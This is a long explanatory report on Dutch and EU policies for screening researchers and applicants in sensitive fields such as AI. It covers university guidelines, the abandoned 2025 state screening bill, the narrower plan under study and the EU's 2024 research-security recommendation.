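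The minister now wants the state to designate the units. One reason is that universities would have been legally required to publish their designations, which would have revealed where the sensitive work is done. But the state would then need technical interpretation, the letter's term for up-to-date knowledge of the science combined with an understanding of national security and the interests at stake. This expertise could settle cases where a university sees no risk in an application but the government has doubts, or where the university does not know whether a technology is sensitive.

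According to the letter, this combination of expertise is scarce and spread across organisations and the research sector. The minister therefore concludes that the government cannot currently organise technical interpretation, and that the education ministry cannot bring the experts together on its own.

If the state made the decision, the designations would stay out of public view, but the people who know the research best would no longer decide. The government had argued for leaving the decision to universities because of that expertise. To judge the interpretability project, an official would have to know how language models produce refusals, which of the methods are already public, and whether a foreign military would gain anything from the rest.

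## How Dutch universities screen applicants now

For now, Dutch universities decide for themselves whether an AI project is sensitive and whether an applicant may join it. A government taskforce checks people against sanctions in departments under enhanced supervision, but elsewhere the minister cannot keep a particular person out. According to a June 2025 letter from the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, if a university insists on a collaboration that the government considers dangerous, the minister first talks to the executive board and can then go to the supervisory board. Suspected espionage goes to the prosecutors and suspected sanctions violations to the enforcement authority.

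### The national guidelines

Universities base their policies on the *Nationale leidraad kennisveiligheid*, non-binding guidelines that the government and the research sector published together in January 2022. The part about hiring, titled "Security checks in recruitment and selection" in the English edition, *National Knowledge Security Guidelines* (2024), gives a role to both the professor and the personnel department (HR). The professor judges whether a candidate suits the job, but should also know the security risks and keep them in mind during interviews. HR staff should look for anything in a CV that needs explaining:

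- work at institutions in higher-risk countries
- unexplained gaps
- a guest appointment at a foreign institution that raises doubts
- unusual side jobs

For some posts, a university can also require a certificate of conduct, the standard Dutch check for a criminal record. According to the guidelines, this certificate covers only the last four years and draws only on Dutch records, so it reveals almost nothing about someone who has just arrived from China or Iran. For such a candidate, the university relies mainly on a CV, which could have been falsified.

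The guidelines also recommend staying in touch with people who leave after working with sensitive technology, and writing confidentiality clauses that outlast the contract. This is sensible, since a PhD candidate who takes know-how abroad will usually do so when the contract ends.

In 2025 the government and the sector clarified the definition of knowledge security, expanded the advice on personnel policy and added principles for tracking risky collaborations. They also added uniform risk indicators, so that institutions would ask at least the same basic questions.

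A fully revised edition followed in the summer of 2026. According to *Guideline* (2026), from the VU Amsterdam news site Ad Valvas, the new edition acknowledges that security measures can harm the openness and academic freedom they are meant to protect. It also requires a "country-neutral and non-discriminatory" approach. Universities must prevent staff from treating every student or researcher from China or Iran as a suspect.

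This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 indicators, under which institutions look specifically at ties to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Even if a university asks every candidate the same questions about past employers and funding, the answers that cause concern will still come mostly from people who studied in those four countries. A neutral procedure can prevent a university from rejecting someone solely because of their nationality, but some nationalities will still be rejected more often than others.

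### The indicators that concern a person

*Indicatoren voor Risico-inschatting Internationale Samenwerkingen Kennisveiligheid* covers collaborations with organisations and excludes individuals except where sanctions or export-control law applies. However, it counts scholarship programmes and academic hospitality as collaborations, and one of its funding questions mentions incoming staff.

Universities also ask similar questions about job applicants. According to de Boer, van Vugt and colleagues (2026), in *Kennisveiligheidsbeleid versterkt*, a study that the education ministry commissioned from the research firms Dialogic and Oberon, institutions often weigh two things: the affiliations of the partner or prospective employee, and the research topic. Applied to a candidate, the indicators come down to these questions:

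- Has the candidate had ties to an organisation outside the EU that is linked to the military, where the country or organisation poses a threat? Institutions look back at least five years, and sometimes ten.
- Who is paying for the candidate, and why? Funding that comes largely from one outside source is a warning sign, as is money from a state that poses a threat.
- Does the research involve sensitive technology that is not yet public, or is it meant for military, police or intelligence use?
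- If the candidate has a foreign scholarship, is the stay shorter than two years, with a topic and supervision from the home country?

Institutions are supposed to consult the list in the 2025 screening bill to decide which technology is sensitive, so its seven broad AI entries influence university screening even though the bill never became law. Basic research can count as less sensitive, but it has no fixed exemption. Some people whom de Boer and colleagues consulted thought that certain fields on the list were obviously not sensitive, and security coordinators said that this caused resistance among their colleagues.

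A single risk does not rule out a collaboration, but several together may make it undesirable. There is no formula for adding up the risks, so two universities could reasonably reach different decisions about the same candidate.

Checking whether a Chinese university has military ties has also become harder. Many institutions used a free database of Chinese universities' links to the armed forces, run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, but it is now behind a paywall. Some Dutch institutions have bought or built alternatives, and many want a Dutch or European one. Until one exists, a candidate's chances may depend on which database the university uses.

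### One application to a technical university

Suppose a Dutch technical university advertises a PhD position in medical image analysis, with a salary paid by the university. One applicant has a bachelor's degree from an ordinary Chinese university and a master's, completed two years ago, from a Chinese university that also does research for the armed forces. Procedures differ between universities, but this application could go as follows.

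The vacancy text may mention the screening, as it does at one of the institutions that de Boer and colleagues visited. Some people who read it will decide not to apply, and counts of rejections do not include them.

When the applications arrive, someone in HR notices the master's degree and alerts the university's knowledge-security team. One institution in the study used to rely on researchers to spot possible risks and send their own questions to the Contact Point, the government's advice desk. Now HR looks for possible risks during the application procedure, and only the team contacts the desk.

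Another institution requires a legal check before it can appoint anyone, even temporarily. Universities that aren't technical have such rules too. According to *Knowledge safety*, an email to physics and astronomy staff at VU Amsterdam, staff must answer six knowledge-security questions before they can hire anyone or extend a contract. Someone already working in the lab can therefore face the check again.

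The knowledge-security team typically includes people from security, legal affairs, information security and HR. Some universities also have contacts in the faculties who know the research. In this case, the master's degree falls within the five-year period, and machine learning is on the list of sensitive technologies. The professor has to explain what the candidate would learn that is not already public. If the project uses hospital scans and the group publishes its methods, that may be very little. The team could approve the appointment, advise against it, or approve it provided the candidate has no access to, say, the group's unpublished work for a drone manufacturer.

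If the team is unsure, it can ask the Contact Point, where several ministries and the intelligence services combine their expertise. Its advice is non-binding and given at an institution's request, according to Dialogic's 2026 evaluation. The Contact Point gave more than 640 pieces of advice in four years, or about 160 a year nationwide, according to the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap. The evaluation found it effective, but a few institutions told de Boer and colleagues that its advice on specific cases, for example in quantum technology, was often not practical enough. The minister wants the Contact Point to start warning institutions about risks without being asked.

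At many universities, a board member makes the final decision in high-risk cases. In this case, the university could reasonably hire the candidate because the research is civilian and mostly public. It would have a much better reason to refuse if the candidate's master's thesis had been about recognising military targets.

Candidates may never learn why they were rejected. Neither the hiring advice in the 2022 guidelines nor the 2025 indicators require a university to give a reason, so it could send a standard rejection email. Candidates who get an interview may be able to explain a gap in their CV or an affiliation, but those rejected earlier have no chance to correct a mistake, such as a confusion between two universities with similar names. EU data-protection law generally lets people request the data that an organisation holds about them, but a candidate would first have to suspect that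 they were rejected on security grounds.

### What the sector study found

De Boer and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 74 institutions in August 2025, and all of them completed it. Only 14 were research universities. Another 37 were universities of applied sciences, which mainly offer professional education, and the rest were national research institutes and their head offices. The institutions rated their own policies on a five-point scale, from no policy to continuous improvement, and stated the level they wanted to reach. The researchers then visited eight institutions and interviewed 32 people, including board members, deans, research leaders and HR staff.

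On recruitment, the institutions gave these answers:

| Level of policy | Institutions now | Institutions that want this level |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 22 | 10 |
| Initial or in development | 31 | 26 |
| Repeatable or defined | 16 | 20 |
| Measured and managed | 5 | 16 |
| Continuous improvement | 0 | 2 |

Of the 74 institutions, 22 had no policy on knowledge security in recruitment and 31 were still developing one. Most AI applicants may still be checked, because many of the smaller universities of applied sciences do little or no sensitive research, and the study does not show how many of the 22 are research universities. Most research universities said they were working to make knowledge security a formal part of recruitment or selection.

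Some institutions had put off their personnel policies because they expected the screening bill to make those policies obsolete. The study appeared in April 2026, and the government dropped the broad plan in June. Those institutions now have to decide whether to develop their own procedures or wait for the narrower version.

The scores are self-assessments, so they show whether an institution thinks it has a procedure, not whether the procedure identifies the right people. They also cannot show how much recruitment policy has improved, because the previous survey had only one general question about personnel policy. The interviews add useful detail, but they were with people who run or apply the policy, not with candidates it had kept out.

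According to the interviews, when a security team advises against one candidate from a high-risk country, the department sometimes concludes that it should no longer hire anyone from that country. The security team did not intend this informal ban and may never find out about it, because the department stops sending it such candidates. The problem matters particularly for AI groups, which get many applications from China and Iran.

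Institutions also find it harder to assess current employees than new applicants. They can warn applicants about screening, but they cannot simply change an employee's terms of employment when the rules change.

Money is another difficulty. The government is providing €80 million through 2031, on top of an earlier €17.6 million. Divided equally among the 74 institutions, the new money would come to just over €1 million each for the whole period. It is meant for physical and digital protection, and institutions can also use it to prepare for a new cybersecurity law. It may pay for a locked lab or a separate computing environment, which institutions describe as a major expense, but it is not earmarked for the staff who assess applicants.

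### How many people universities turn away

In 2025, NOS found that hundreds of collaborations and job applications had been abandoned. The education minister cited this as confirmation that the policy has a noticeable effect on universities. But the total counts collaborations and job applications together, so it does not show how many applicants missed out on a job or how many of them worked on AI.

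TU Delft has reported about 700 cases and 100 rejections a year. This amounts to rejecting one applicant in seven only if all 700 cases were applicants and all the rejections came from that group. If the cases include partnerships, as the NOS total does, these two numbers are not enough to calculate a rate for applicants. Even a correct rate would probably apply only to people whose files had reached the security team, not to everyone who applied.

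Still, university screening probably keeps out far more people than the binding state scheme does. The taskforce for enhanced supervision refused or warned about only fifteen people in six years. If one in five of Delft's rejections concerned a person, that university alone would turn away about twenty people a year. Delft's 700 cases a year also exceed the Contact Point's total for the whole country over four years, so universities must be settling most cases without its advice.

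### Chinese scholarships and European visitors

Eindhoven University of Technology and Maastricht University have gone further than case-by-case checks and suspended PhD places funded by Chinese state (CSC) scholarships. There is a reasonable security argument for this, since the funder is part of the government that the Dutch services consider the greatest threat, and a scholarship can oblige its holder to return to China. Suspending the places also spares the university from investigating each candidate's background with incomplete information.

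However, the national indicators do not support rejecting every CSC candidate. The warning about short stays directed from the home country does not apply to someone who comes for a full four-year PhD with a Dutch supervisor and a topic chosen in the Netherlands. If the candidate also has a civilian degree and works on public methods, the main remaining concern is the source of the money. A suspension treats this person the same as a graduate of a military university who wants to work on drones. It may also do little to prevent leaks if the same people can apply for salaried positions instead.

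The University of Twente became involved in a dispute over a different group, visiting professors from other European countries. Under the 2022 guidelines, universities cannot screen short-term visitors in advance because they do not employ them. The advice is to limit what visitors can see by registering them, accompanying them and keeping them out of the most sensitive places.

A university that wants to be country-neutral cannot easily exempt European professors from checks, even if checking people from allied countries can seem excessive. A professor in Germany or Italy may also have a second appointment in China. The visitor's access matters more than their home country. A professor who comes to give a public lecture on neural networks poses hardly any risk, whereas one who gets an account on the computing cluster for three months has much the same access as a new employee.

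### Academic freedom

Some institutions told de Boer and colleagues that knowledge security restricts academic freedom, because it affects whom they can hire and work with. In some cases it also determines which topics researchers can study and what information they can use. Some people worried that colleagues were using knowledge security as a pretext for refusing partnerships, such as those with fossil-fuel companies, that they opposed for other reasons.

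Other institutions think screening protects academic freedom, because checking partners and funding can prevent a foreign government from covertly influencing research or pressuring staff. More interviewees held this view than in the previous survey, conducted in 2023 and 2024. They attributed the growing support partly to international conflicts and the media coverage of them.

Both views can be right, because they concern different people. A researcher already at the university may be safer if it turns down money from a government that censors its critics, but an applicant it rejects over an old affiliation loses an opportunity and gains no protection.

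The protective argument would be stronger if universities also did more for staff under pressure. Only 25 of the 74 institutions give specific attention to threats to people's safety from foreign influence, the same number as in the previous survey. Most of those 25 rely on confidential counsellors, and the interviews suggest that international staff who grew up under repressive governments often distrust such official channels.

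## The Dutch plan for state screening and why its broad form was dropped

For about four years, Dutch governments planned to move part of the decision about applicants from universities to the state. Education minister Robbert Dijkgraaf announced in 2022 that the state would screen researchers and master's students in sensitive fields. His successor, Eppo Bruins, put the bill, the *Wet screening kennisveiligheid*, out for public consultation in April 2025. In June 2026 the current minister, Rianne Letschert, concluded that the broad plan was not feasible. Parliament never voted on the bill, but a narrower law would probably reuse much of its procedure.

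### Who would have needed the minister's approval

The bill covered researchers, teachers, technical support staff and students who would get access to sensitive technology in a unit the university had designated. Technical support included operating or maintaining lab equipment and looking after the unit's computer systems. The bill did not require screening for cleaners, who may well have keys to the lab, or for administrators and board members.

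The bill would have exempted people who already needed a security clearance for the same work and people whom the minister had already approved for the same sensitive technology. A postdoc could therefore have moved from Delft to Twente without a new application. However, approval to study did not count as approval to do research, so a master's student who stayed on for a PhD would have had to apply again. The bill also did not specify how similar two technologies had to be to count as the same, so a researcher approved for reinforcement learning might have needed new approval to work on robot swarms.

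Article 26 was meant to contain transitional rules for people already working or studying in a designated unit, but in the consultation text it had only a heading. An AI group could not know whether only new recruits would have to apply or current members would too.

The working estimate was 8,000 screenings a year. According to Delta's *Further delay in screening scientists in sensitive fields*, the plan would have affected about 40 percent of researchers hired in science and engineering, plus master's students in those fields. The taskforce for enhanced supervision handled 2,019 applications in six years, so the new system would have had to process almost 24 times as many per year. But 8,000 is less than a tenth of the security clearance decisions that the AIVD counted in 2025. The Dutch state can evidently check people in large numbers, though it has much less experience of judging what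 they would learn in a machine-learning lab.

Each university would have had to assess which of its units were sensitive before screening could start. It would have reported the result to the minister, and would have had to repeat the assessment to remove a unit from the list. It could have asked the minister how to apply the rules.

### From job offer to decision

Screening would have come at the end of the hiring process. The university would first choose its candidate, then fill in its part of a digital form and send it on. The candidate would decide whether to continue and, if so, add a copy of an identity document, a CV, diplomas and a list of publications. A candidate who did not want to be screened could withdraw, but would have to give up the position.

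The university could submit only one candidate per position. The government did not want the state to investigate the private lives of people who might not get the job, or to let several candidates believe that the position was theirs. This protected applicants, but a university whose candidate failed would have to start again with someone else.

The education minister would formally have made the decision, and Justis was the intended screening authority. Justis is the government agency that already handles certificates of conduct. The minister could weigh only these five factors:

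1. whether the candidate is personally subject to sanctions
2. personal conduct and circumstances that raise doubts about giving the candidate access
3. ties to, or influence by, a state that is trying to acquire sensitive technology from Dutch institutions, if the minister has concrete indications that it is doing so
4. criminal offences
5. failure to cooperate with the investigation

The category "personal conduct and circumstances" makes the list broader than it looks. According to the memorandum, this category includes the candidate's education, jobs, countries of residence, publications, funding, scientific network and intended career, as well as risks connected to a partner, parents or children.

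The factor about foreign states is also broad, because the minister needs concrete indications about the state, not about the candidate. The Dutch services already write that China seeks sensitive knowledge from Dutch institutions, so a Chinese applicant's case would mostly have depended on what counts as a tie to the state. The memorandum mentions continuing contact with the state, earlier work for a risky institution and a relevant military past, but leaves the full definition for later.

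Criminal offences would have counted only if they were relevant and on a list that the minister still had to draw up. According to the memorandum, stealing trade secrets would matter but shoplifting would not.

Justis would first have checked whether the publication list was complete and the documents were genuine. It would then have looked for sanctions problems and, if it found none, for risks to national security. Most applications could presumably have ended there. If something needed further investigation, Justis could have searched public sources about the person, asked experts to interpret the technology or interviewed the candidate. It could also have got information from the immigration minister, the candidate's referees and Nuffic, the organisation that evaluates foreign diplomas. The minister could have asked the intelligence services to search their existing files, but they would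 not have gathered new information.

The minister had four weeks to decide, extendable by up to four more. This period paused while the minister waited for additional information from the candidate. If a university picks someone for a PhD on drone swarms and Justis receives the application on 8 March, the decision is due by 5 April, or by 3 May with the full extension. If Justis asks for a missing diploma certificate and the candidate's old university takes three weeks to send it, the extended deadline moves to 24 May. If the minister then refuses, the university can submit its second choice, but that person has probably accepted another job by then.

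These are maximum terms, and many decisions might have come sooner. Enhanced supervision took 2.8 weeks on average in 2024. But that scheme handles far fewer people, and nobody knows whether Justis could have matched that speed with 8,000 applications a year.

### Refusals, records and fines

If the minister objected, the university could not accept the risk itself, but it could still give the person work in a unit it had not designated. The bill left the consequences for the employment contract to ordinary labour law, so a careful university would have waited for approval before signing or made the contract conditional on it.

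The candidate would have received the decision with reasons, while the university would have learned only the outcome. The memorandum warns that the reasons for a refusal would be brief. Such brevity is understandable when the information comes from an intelligence service, but it makes a refusal harder to contest.

Under the bill, a refused candidate could have objected to the minister and then appealed to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest general administrative court. The government skipped the lower court so that candidates would get a final answer sooner, but a PhD position could easily have gone to someone else before the judges ruled. Applicants whom a university rejects on security grounds today may not learn the reason, so the bill would still have given them considerably more protection.

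The bill required the minister to destroy personal data within two years, except for refusals, which would be kept for 15 years after they became final. The minister could also pass a decision to the foreign ministry for use in visa procedures, so a refusal might have affected someone well beyond one vacancy. The bill allowed the minister to process data on political opinions, ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation where necessary for the screening. The Dutch data protection authority nevertheless seems to have been fairly satisfied, as Letschert wrote that its advice gave confidence that the bill struck a good balance on privacy.

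Universities would have faced fines if they failed to designate units properly, did not tell candidates about the screening or let someone in without approval. The maximum fine was that of the highest category in Dutch criminal law, just over €1 million in 2025. This would have given universities a good reason to designate too many units when in doubt.

### Why Dutch citizens were included

The Netherlands had already tried screening by nationality and lost in court. In 2006 the UN Security Council called on states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranian nationals that could contribute to Iran's nuclear programme. The Dutch government responded in 2008 with rules that kept Iranian nationals out of certain nuclear sites and courses unless they obtained an exemption. The rules also affected dual Iranian-Dutch nationals.

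A group of those affected sued the state and won in a district court in 2010. An appeal court agreed, and the Supreme Court upheld the outcome in December 2012. The Security Council had left countries some freedom in how to prevent such teaching, and the government had not sufficiently justified singling people out by nationality. Enhanced supervision, introduced later, does not distinguish by nationality.

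The first plans for state screening nevertheless covered only researchers and master's students from outside the EU, and exempted people from Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. The government wanted to screen those covered before they applied for a residence permit. EU law already treats them differently from EU citizens at that stage, since EU citizens need no permit to live in the Netherlands. The government hoped it would not have to justify the difference if the screening was part of the immigration procedure, because the ban on discrimination would then not apply.

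In a letter of January 2025, the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap reported that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights doubted this argument. The ministry had then asked the state's lawyers for a second opinion, and they reached the same conclusion. Their reading seems sensible, because a residence permit determines whether someone may live in the country, while the screening was about what they might learn in a lab.

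Bruins decided to drop nationality as a criterion and screen everyone who would get access, including Dutch citizens. There is also a security argument for this, because under the earlier plan someone could have entered through another member state and then started work in a Dutch lab without a check. A Dutch professor with a paid second appointment at a Chinese military university would also have escaped screening.

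The ministry was too optimistic in saying that the new approach removed the risk of direct and indirect discrimination. The memorandum treats institutions as risky if, for example, they have links to the military or intelligence services of countries such as China and Iran. As with the universities' own checks, suspicion would still have fallen mostly on people who studied there. Looking at someone's own history is easier to defend than excluding everyone of the same nationality, but the government would have had to avoid using a degree from Tehran as a proxy for Iranian nationality.

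The 2026 coalition agreement again called for screening only researchers and PhD candidates from outside the EU. In its letter of June 2026, the Dutch government repeated that aim but explained that it was not legally tenable. Because the state cannot exempt EU citizens, it can reduce the number of screenings only by covering less research or exempting people for other reasons, such as being a student.

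### The government's case for acting

The government argued that universities could not assess the greatest risks on their own because they lacked the intelligence services' information and enough expertise in national security. It also argued that a state authority could treat similar cases alike and provide a proper appeal. In April 2025 the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science wrote that geopolitical developments had made screening more relevant than ever.

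It also expected the law to discourage some people from applying and to make foreign states less likely to send someone. The screening authority could notice patterns that no single university could easily see, such as several applicants from one network trying to enter the same field, and warn universities about them.

The government considered less drastic options. Certificates of conduct were of little use for newcomers from outside the EU. Ordinary security clearances do not cover students, and the services can refuse one to a foreign researcher if they cannot find out enough about the person's time abroad. This is often the case for countries with which they do not cooperate. Extending clearances to university labs could have kept out many people the services knew nothing bad about.

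The arguments about equal treatment and legal protection are convincing, given how differently universities handle applicants now. But the bill would have solved only part of the problem, because universities would still have decided which units to designate. A candidate might have needed approval to join one AI lab but not a similar one.

The memorandum acknowledges that screening has limits. A decision reflects only what is known at the time, so it cannot rule out that someone comes under pressure later. Screening would also achieve little if others could reach the same files through a poorly secured network. It is therefore uncertain how much screening would have reduced leaks, and the government offered no estimate.

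### Objections to delay, cost and workability

Universiteiten van Nederland (UNL), the universities' association, thought the bill would do more harm than good. Its chair, Caspar van den Berg, said it would lead to "an unworkable number of screenings" and make the Netherlands unattractive to international talent, Delta reported. He also doubted whether it would improve security.

Universities worried particularly about waiting times. Good machine-learning candidates often have several offers, and a foreign university or a company that can sign a contract next week has an advantage over a Dutch university that may need eight weeks for a security decision. Companies in the Netherlands would not have had to wait either, because the bill applied only to universities and other knowledge institutions. A candidate who was turned away from a university lab or tired of waiting might have taken a job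 on similar technology at a nearby company.

Cost was the other main complaint. The newspaper NRC reported in April 2025 that the law would cost universities tens of millions of euros, and members of the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, questioned the minister about it. Much of the work would have been separating sensitive research from everything around it, physically and digitally, which universities expected to be difficult even with enough money.

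The universities had an interest in keeping control of their own hiring, so their objections call for some caution. But official bodies without that interest also found serious gaps. The Advisory Board on Regulatory Burden (ATR), which examines the paperwork and costs that new laws create, concluded that the government had not shown that universities could work with the bill. It also wanted better evidence on several points that the screening was useful and necessary. Without that evidence, no one could tell whether the burden was proportionate to the benefit.

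The education inspectorate was supposed to enforce the law, but could not tell from the draft whether it would be able to, partly because it did not know exactly what the bill meant by "access". The entire screening duty depended on whether someone would get access. In an AI group, the word could mean an account on the computing cluster, permission to open a particular folder, or hearing about unpublished results at a weekly meeting.

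Other bodies were more positive. The Administrative Jurisdiction Division and the Council for the Judiciary supported the arrangements for appeals. Justis said it could do the screening if the government made certain changes to the bill, including a limited, phased start. It also needed suitable offices, secure computer systems and enough money. Much of the system could therefore have worked, given time and funding, but deciding where to apply it was more difficult.

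The universities did not oppose protecting sensitive knowledge. They disagreed with the government mostly about who should do it and how much research it should cover.

### The letter of June 2026

Letschert assessed the bill for effectiveness, workability and proportionality. NL Times' *Minister scraps proposal for extensive screening of foreign researchers* (2026) reported that she had called her predecessors' plans unrealistic. Her wording in the letter itself is more careful, and she insists that doing nothing is not an option.

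To be effective, screening had to address the greatest risks and leave room for open international research. The bill was too imprecise to do both, and the extra applications could have led to longer waiting times and fewer foreign researchers. Letschert wrote that the screening would then defeat its purpose.

Partial screening can also fail more directly, when unscreened partners have access to the same work. Suppose a university and a company develop a navigation system together and share the code. Screening the university's researchers achieves little if the company's engineers can open every file without being screened. Partner universities in neighbouring countries present a similar problem. Letschert therefore wanted to coordinate the Dutch rules with those for companies and with policies abroad.

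The letter cites the objections from the inspectorate, ATR and the universities about workability. Designating the units was another obstacle, because universities would have had to publish their lists and the state lacked the expertise to designate them itself. Letschert also expected the costs to be considerably higher than planned, although some of the organisations involved could not estimate them from the draft. Her ministry, which also funds universities and research, would have had to cover any shortfall.

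Screening is proportionate if the burden is reasonable given the risk and no lighter measure would achieve the same result. Letschert wrote that she could judge this only after answering the questions about effectiveness and workability, yet she concluded that the bill had failed all three tests. It would be more accurate to say that the bill failed on effectiveness and workability, and that the government never established whether it could pass the test of proportionality.

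This does not undermine the decision, because a screening system is not ready to become law if it cannot identify sensitive research and its inspector does not know what to enforce. But the letter leaves open whether a better version would be worthwhile.

### The narrower plan

On 30 October 2026, Letschert sent parliament an update, *Stand van zaken haalbaarheidsanalyse screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), on her study of whether narrow screening is feasible. Vox's *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026) sets out the main choices. Combined with the changes from June, the differences from the bill look like this:

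| Question | 2025 bill | Narrow screening under study |
|---|---|---|
| Which technologies? | 21 areas, each with subfields | A shorter list, with no decision yet on what remains |
| Who needs screening? | Researchers, teachers, technical staff and students, mostly at master's level | Perhaps researchers only |
| Does nationality matter? | No | No, for legal reasons |
| Who designates the units? | The university | The state, if it can organise the expertise |
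| What about companies? | Outside the bill | Rules coordinated with those for universities |

The shorter list matters most for AI. If machine learning stays on it without limits, most AI departments will still have to be assessed. If the government instead names particular uses, such as military drones, many AI researchers will fall outside the screening. Letschert has not yet said which fields will remain.

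Leaving out students would reduce the number of applications and spare universities much of the work around course enrolment. There is some risk, because a master's student writing a thesis in an AI lab may use the same unpublished code as a PhD candidate. But most students stay for less time and learn less of the know-how that is hard to get from papers. A university could also keep thesis students off its few sensitive projects, which seems much easier than having the state screen all of these students.

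Letschert is also considering replacing state screening with a legal requirement for universities to have their own access policies. This would preserve universities' control over hiring, could make the weaker institutions catch up, and might be cheaper for the state. However, universities would still lack the intelligence services' information, and rejected candidates would still have no independent appeal unless the law provided one.

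According to Vox, UNL prefers to let universities take responsibility themselves and warns against treating them all alike, since some face much less risk than others. It also wants clearer guidance on dual-use research, such as work on drones. KNAW and the research funder NWO welcomed the narrower approach but still see risks of unintended discrimination and harm to academic freedom. The government has set aside €100 million in total for knowledge security, most of it presumably already announced.

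Narrow screening would make the shortage of expertise easier to manage only if the list is specific enough that most projects do not need an expert opinion. The study will have to show that such a list is possible, as well as that there would be fewer screenings. Letschert hopes to report on feasibility in spring 2027.

Meanwhile, the government has been looking at a more basic problem, fraud in the documents on which any screening would depend. An earlier study, *Aan de poort*, found that Dutch institutions check identity documents at several points but pay less attention to CVs and references. On 19 November 2026 Letschert sent parliament a follow-up by the research organisation RAND. According to her letter, *Rapport Identiteits- en documentfraude in de context van kennisveiligheid* (2026), RAND examined how the Netherlands, Australia, Germany and Sweden check for identity and document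 fraud, and which safeguards work. An applicant who leaves a military university off a CV may pass either state or university screening if nobody checks what they were doing in those years.

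## European Union recommendations and funding conditions

The Dutch education minister wants to coordinate her country's rules with policies abroad, but the EU cannot impose a common screening system because its treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The European Commission, the EU's executive, cannot order a university to reject an applicant or make a government check researchers. The EU can regulate trade, so its export-control rules bind universities, and it can decide who receives its funding, but otherwise it has so far relied on advice.

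### The Recommendation of May 2024

The main text is the *Council Recommendation of 23 May 2024 on enhancing research security* (2024), adopted by the Council of the European Union, which brings together national ministers. One delegation still had concerns in April 2024, according to a Council note, but the final vote was unanimous (European Commission, *Research Security Monitor 2025*, 2026). The Recommendation is not legally binding, and governments can go further, for example by passing a screening law.

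The EU recommendation's definition of research security covers the same three concerns as the Dutch one: unwanted transfer of knowledge, malign influence, and violations of ethics or integrity. It is meant to protect more than dual-use research, and describes critical fields as important to economic competitiveness and social welfare as well as security. But it also recommends that governments avoid protectionism. Security and economic aims are hard to separate in AI, because the same model can be useful to an army and affect a company's market share.

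The Council asks governments to agree on a national approach with their research sector, set up an advice service and put universities in touch with the intelligence agencies. The Dutch Contact Point is such a service, but the European Commission notes that the Contact Point cannot deal with queries about individuals. A university with doubts about an applicant can presumably still ask about the applicant's former institute or the technology.

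Research funders should consider security when they assess applications. If a selected project raises concerns, they should agree with the university on how to manage the risk, without delaying the grant unnecessarily. Universities should investigate prospective partners, refer difficult cases to senior management and disclose their researchers' funding and affiliations in publications.

### What it says about recruitment

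Most of the Recommendation covers cooperation with organisations outside the EU, or with researchers whom those organisations fund. A PhD candidate on a CSC scholarship fits because a Chinese state body funds the place. A candidate from the same Chinese university who applies for a salaried job in Eindhoven does not obviously fit, since the employer would be Dutch. The Council only asks governments to consider extending the measures to researchers' mobility, "where relevant, and based on risk-assessment".

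Its advice to universities is more direct. They should train recruiters to notice anything worrying in applications for research positions, as part of a "structural vetting process", especially in fields the Commission lists as critical, which include AI. An AI department that follows this advice would check applicants for salaried jobs too. Universities should also find out whether talent programmes sponsored by foreign governments place undesirable obligations on the people they fund.

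The Recommendation does not specify what should count as worrying, who should decide, or whether candidates should get a chance to respond. Like the Dutch guidelines, it does not require universities to give a reason for rejecting a candidate.

The Council also wants universities to separate particularly sensitive labs, data and systems from the rest, and to give access only to people who need it for their work. Unlike vetting, this also limits the damage if an employee comes under pressure after being hired.

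### Academic freedom and discrimination

The Council of the European Union says that all these measures should go no further than the risk requires, and should aim to manage risk rather than avoid it. Universities keep primary responsibility for their international work. The Council describes academic freedom as including the freedom to choose research partners from around the world.

Governments and universities should also try to prevent direct and indirect discrimination. A rule discriminates indirectly if it looks neutral but puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. For example, a refusal to hire graduates of military universities applies to all applicants, but in an AI department it will mostly affect Chinese applicants. The university may be able to justify this refusal for a project on drones, but it would have much more trouble justifying a ban on everyone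 with a Chinese degree.

The Council wants policies to be "country-agnostic", meaning they address risks wherever these come from. In the Monitor, the European Commission warns that concentrating on a few countries can lead people to overlook threats from others and can stigmatise whole groups. However, the partner's home country is one of the four factors in the Council's own method for assessing risk, along with the EU institution's vulnerabilities, the research field and the partner organisation. The Dutch guidelines' country-neutral approach has the same difficulty.

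### How far member states have got

The Council asked the Commission to report on progress every two years and to use clear indicators. The first Monitor, published in February 2026, is qualitative and does not count how many member states have reached each stage. The Commission based it on desk research on all 27 countries from the first half of 2025 and a limited number of interviews with national experts and policymakers. Croatia gave no input. Member states had asked for a light reporting burden, and the Commission chose to highlight interesting initiatives rather than expose gaps.

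It describes progress in five phases:

1. **Initial:** people react to incidents, and much depends on a few individuals.
2. **Exploratory:** the country defines the problem and considers a more structured response.
3. **Implementation:** it introduces measures and support services.
4. **Integration:** safeguards become part of normal procedures.
5. **Maintenance:** the country audits, tests and updates its measures.

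Many member states are in the exploratory or implementation phase, and only a few are further along. The Monitor does not name the countries still in the initial phase, but they are among the 16 without a case study in its chapter on national approaches. A country's phase shows how developed its policy is, not how strict, so a country with light rules could reach the last phase if it tests them regularly.

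Most research funders are at an early stage in handling security risks. Some ask applicants to assess their own risks but do not always verify the answers. Others are unsure whether they may deny funding on security grounds. Few exclude whole categories of projects in advance, except to comply with sanctions.

The Commission concludes that the Recommendation has had an impact at all levels. However, the Commission proposed the Recommendation itself, and some countries had started work years earlier. The Dutch government, for example, began work on its approach in 2020. Without a comparable survey from before May 2024, the Monitor cannot show how much would have happened without the Recommendation. It is more convincing on the differences between countries, because showing these requires only a comparison at one point in time.

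### The centre of expertise and the due-diligence platform

The Commission is creating an in-house European Centre of Expertise on Research Security, according to the European University Association's *Research security and universities*. The centre is to run training, collect good practice and study the threats. It may also study whether research-security measures work, which would be particularly useful because there is so little evidence.

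The Commission planned to launch the centre's core functions around mid-2026. In its letter of 11 June 2026, the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap still listed setting up the centre among the initiatives the Dutch minister supports.

The planned due-diligence platform, a secure online system with reliable information about foreign research institutes, could be more useful to recruiters. The Commission expected a pilot version at the end of 2026. Many Dutch institutions want a European alternative to the Australian database that is now behind a paywall. But the platform would only describe institutes, so a university would still have to find out what a candidate did at an institute.

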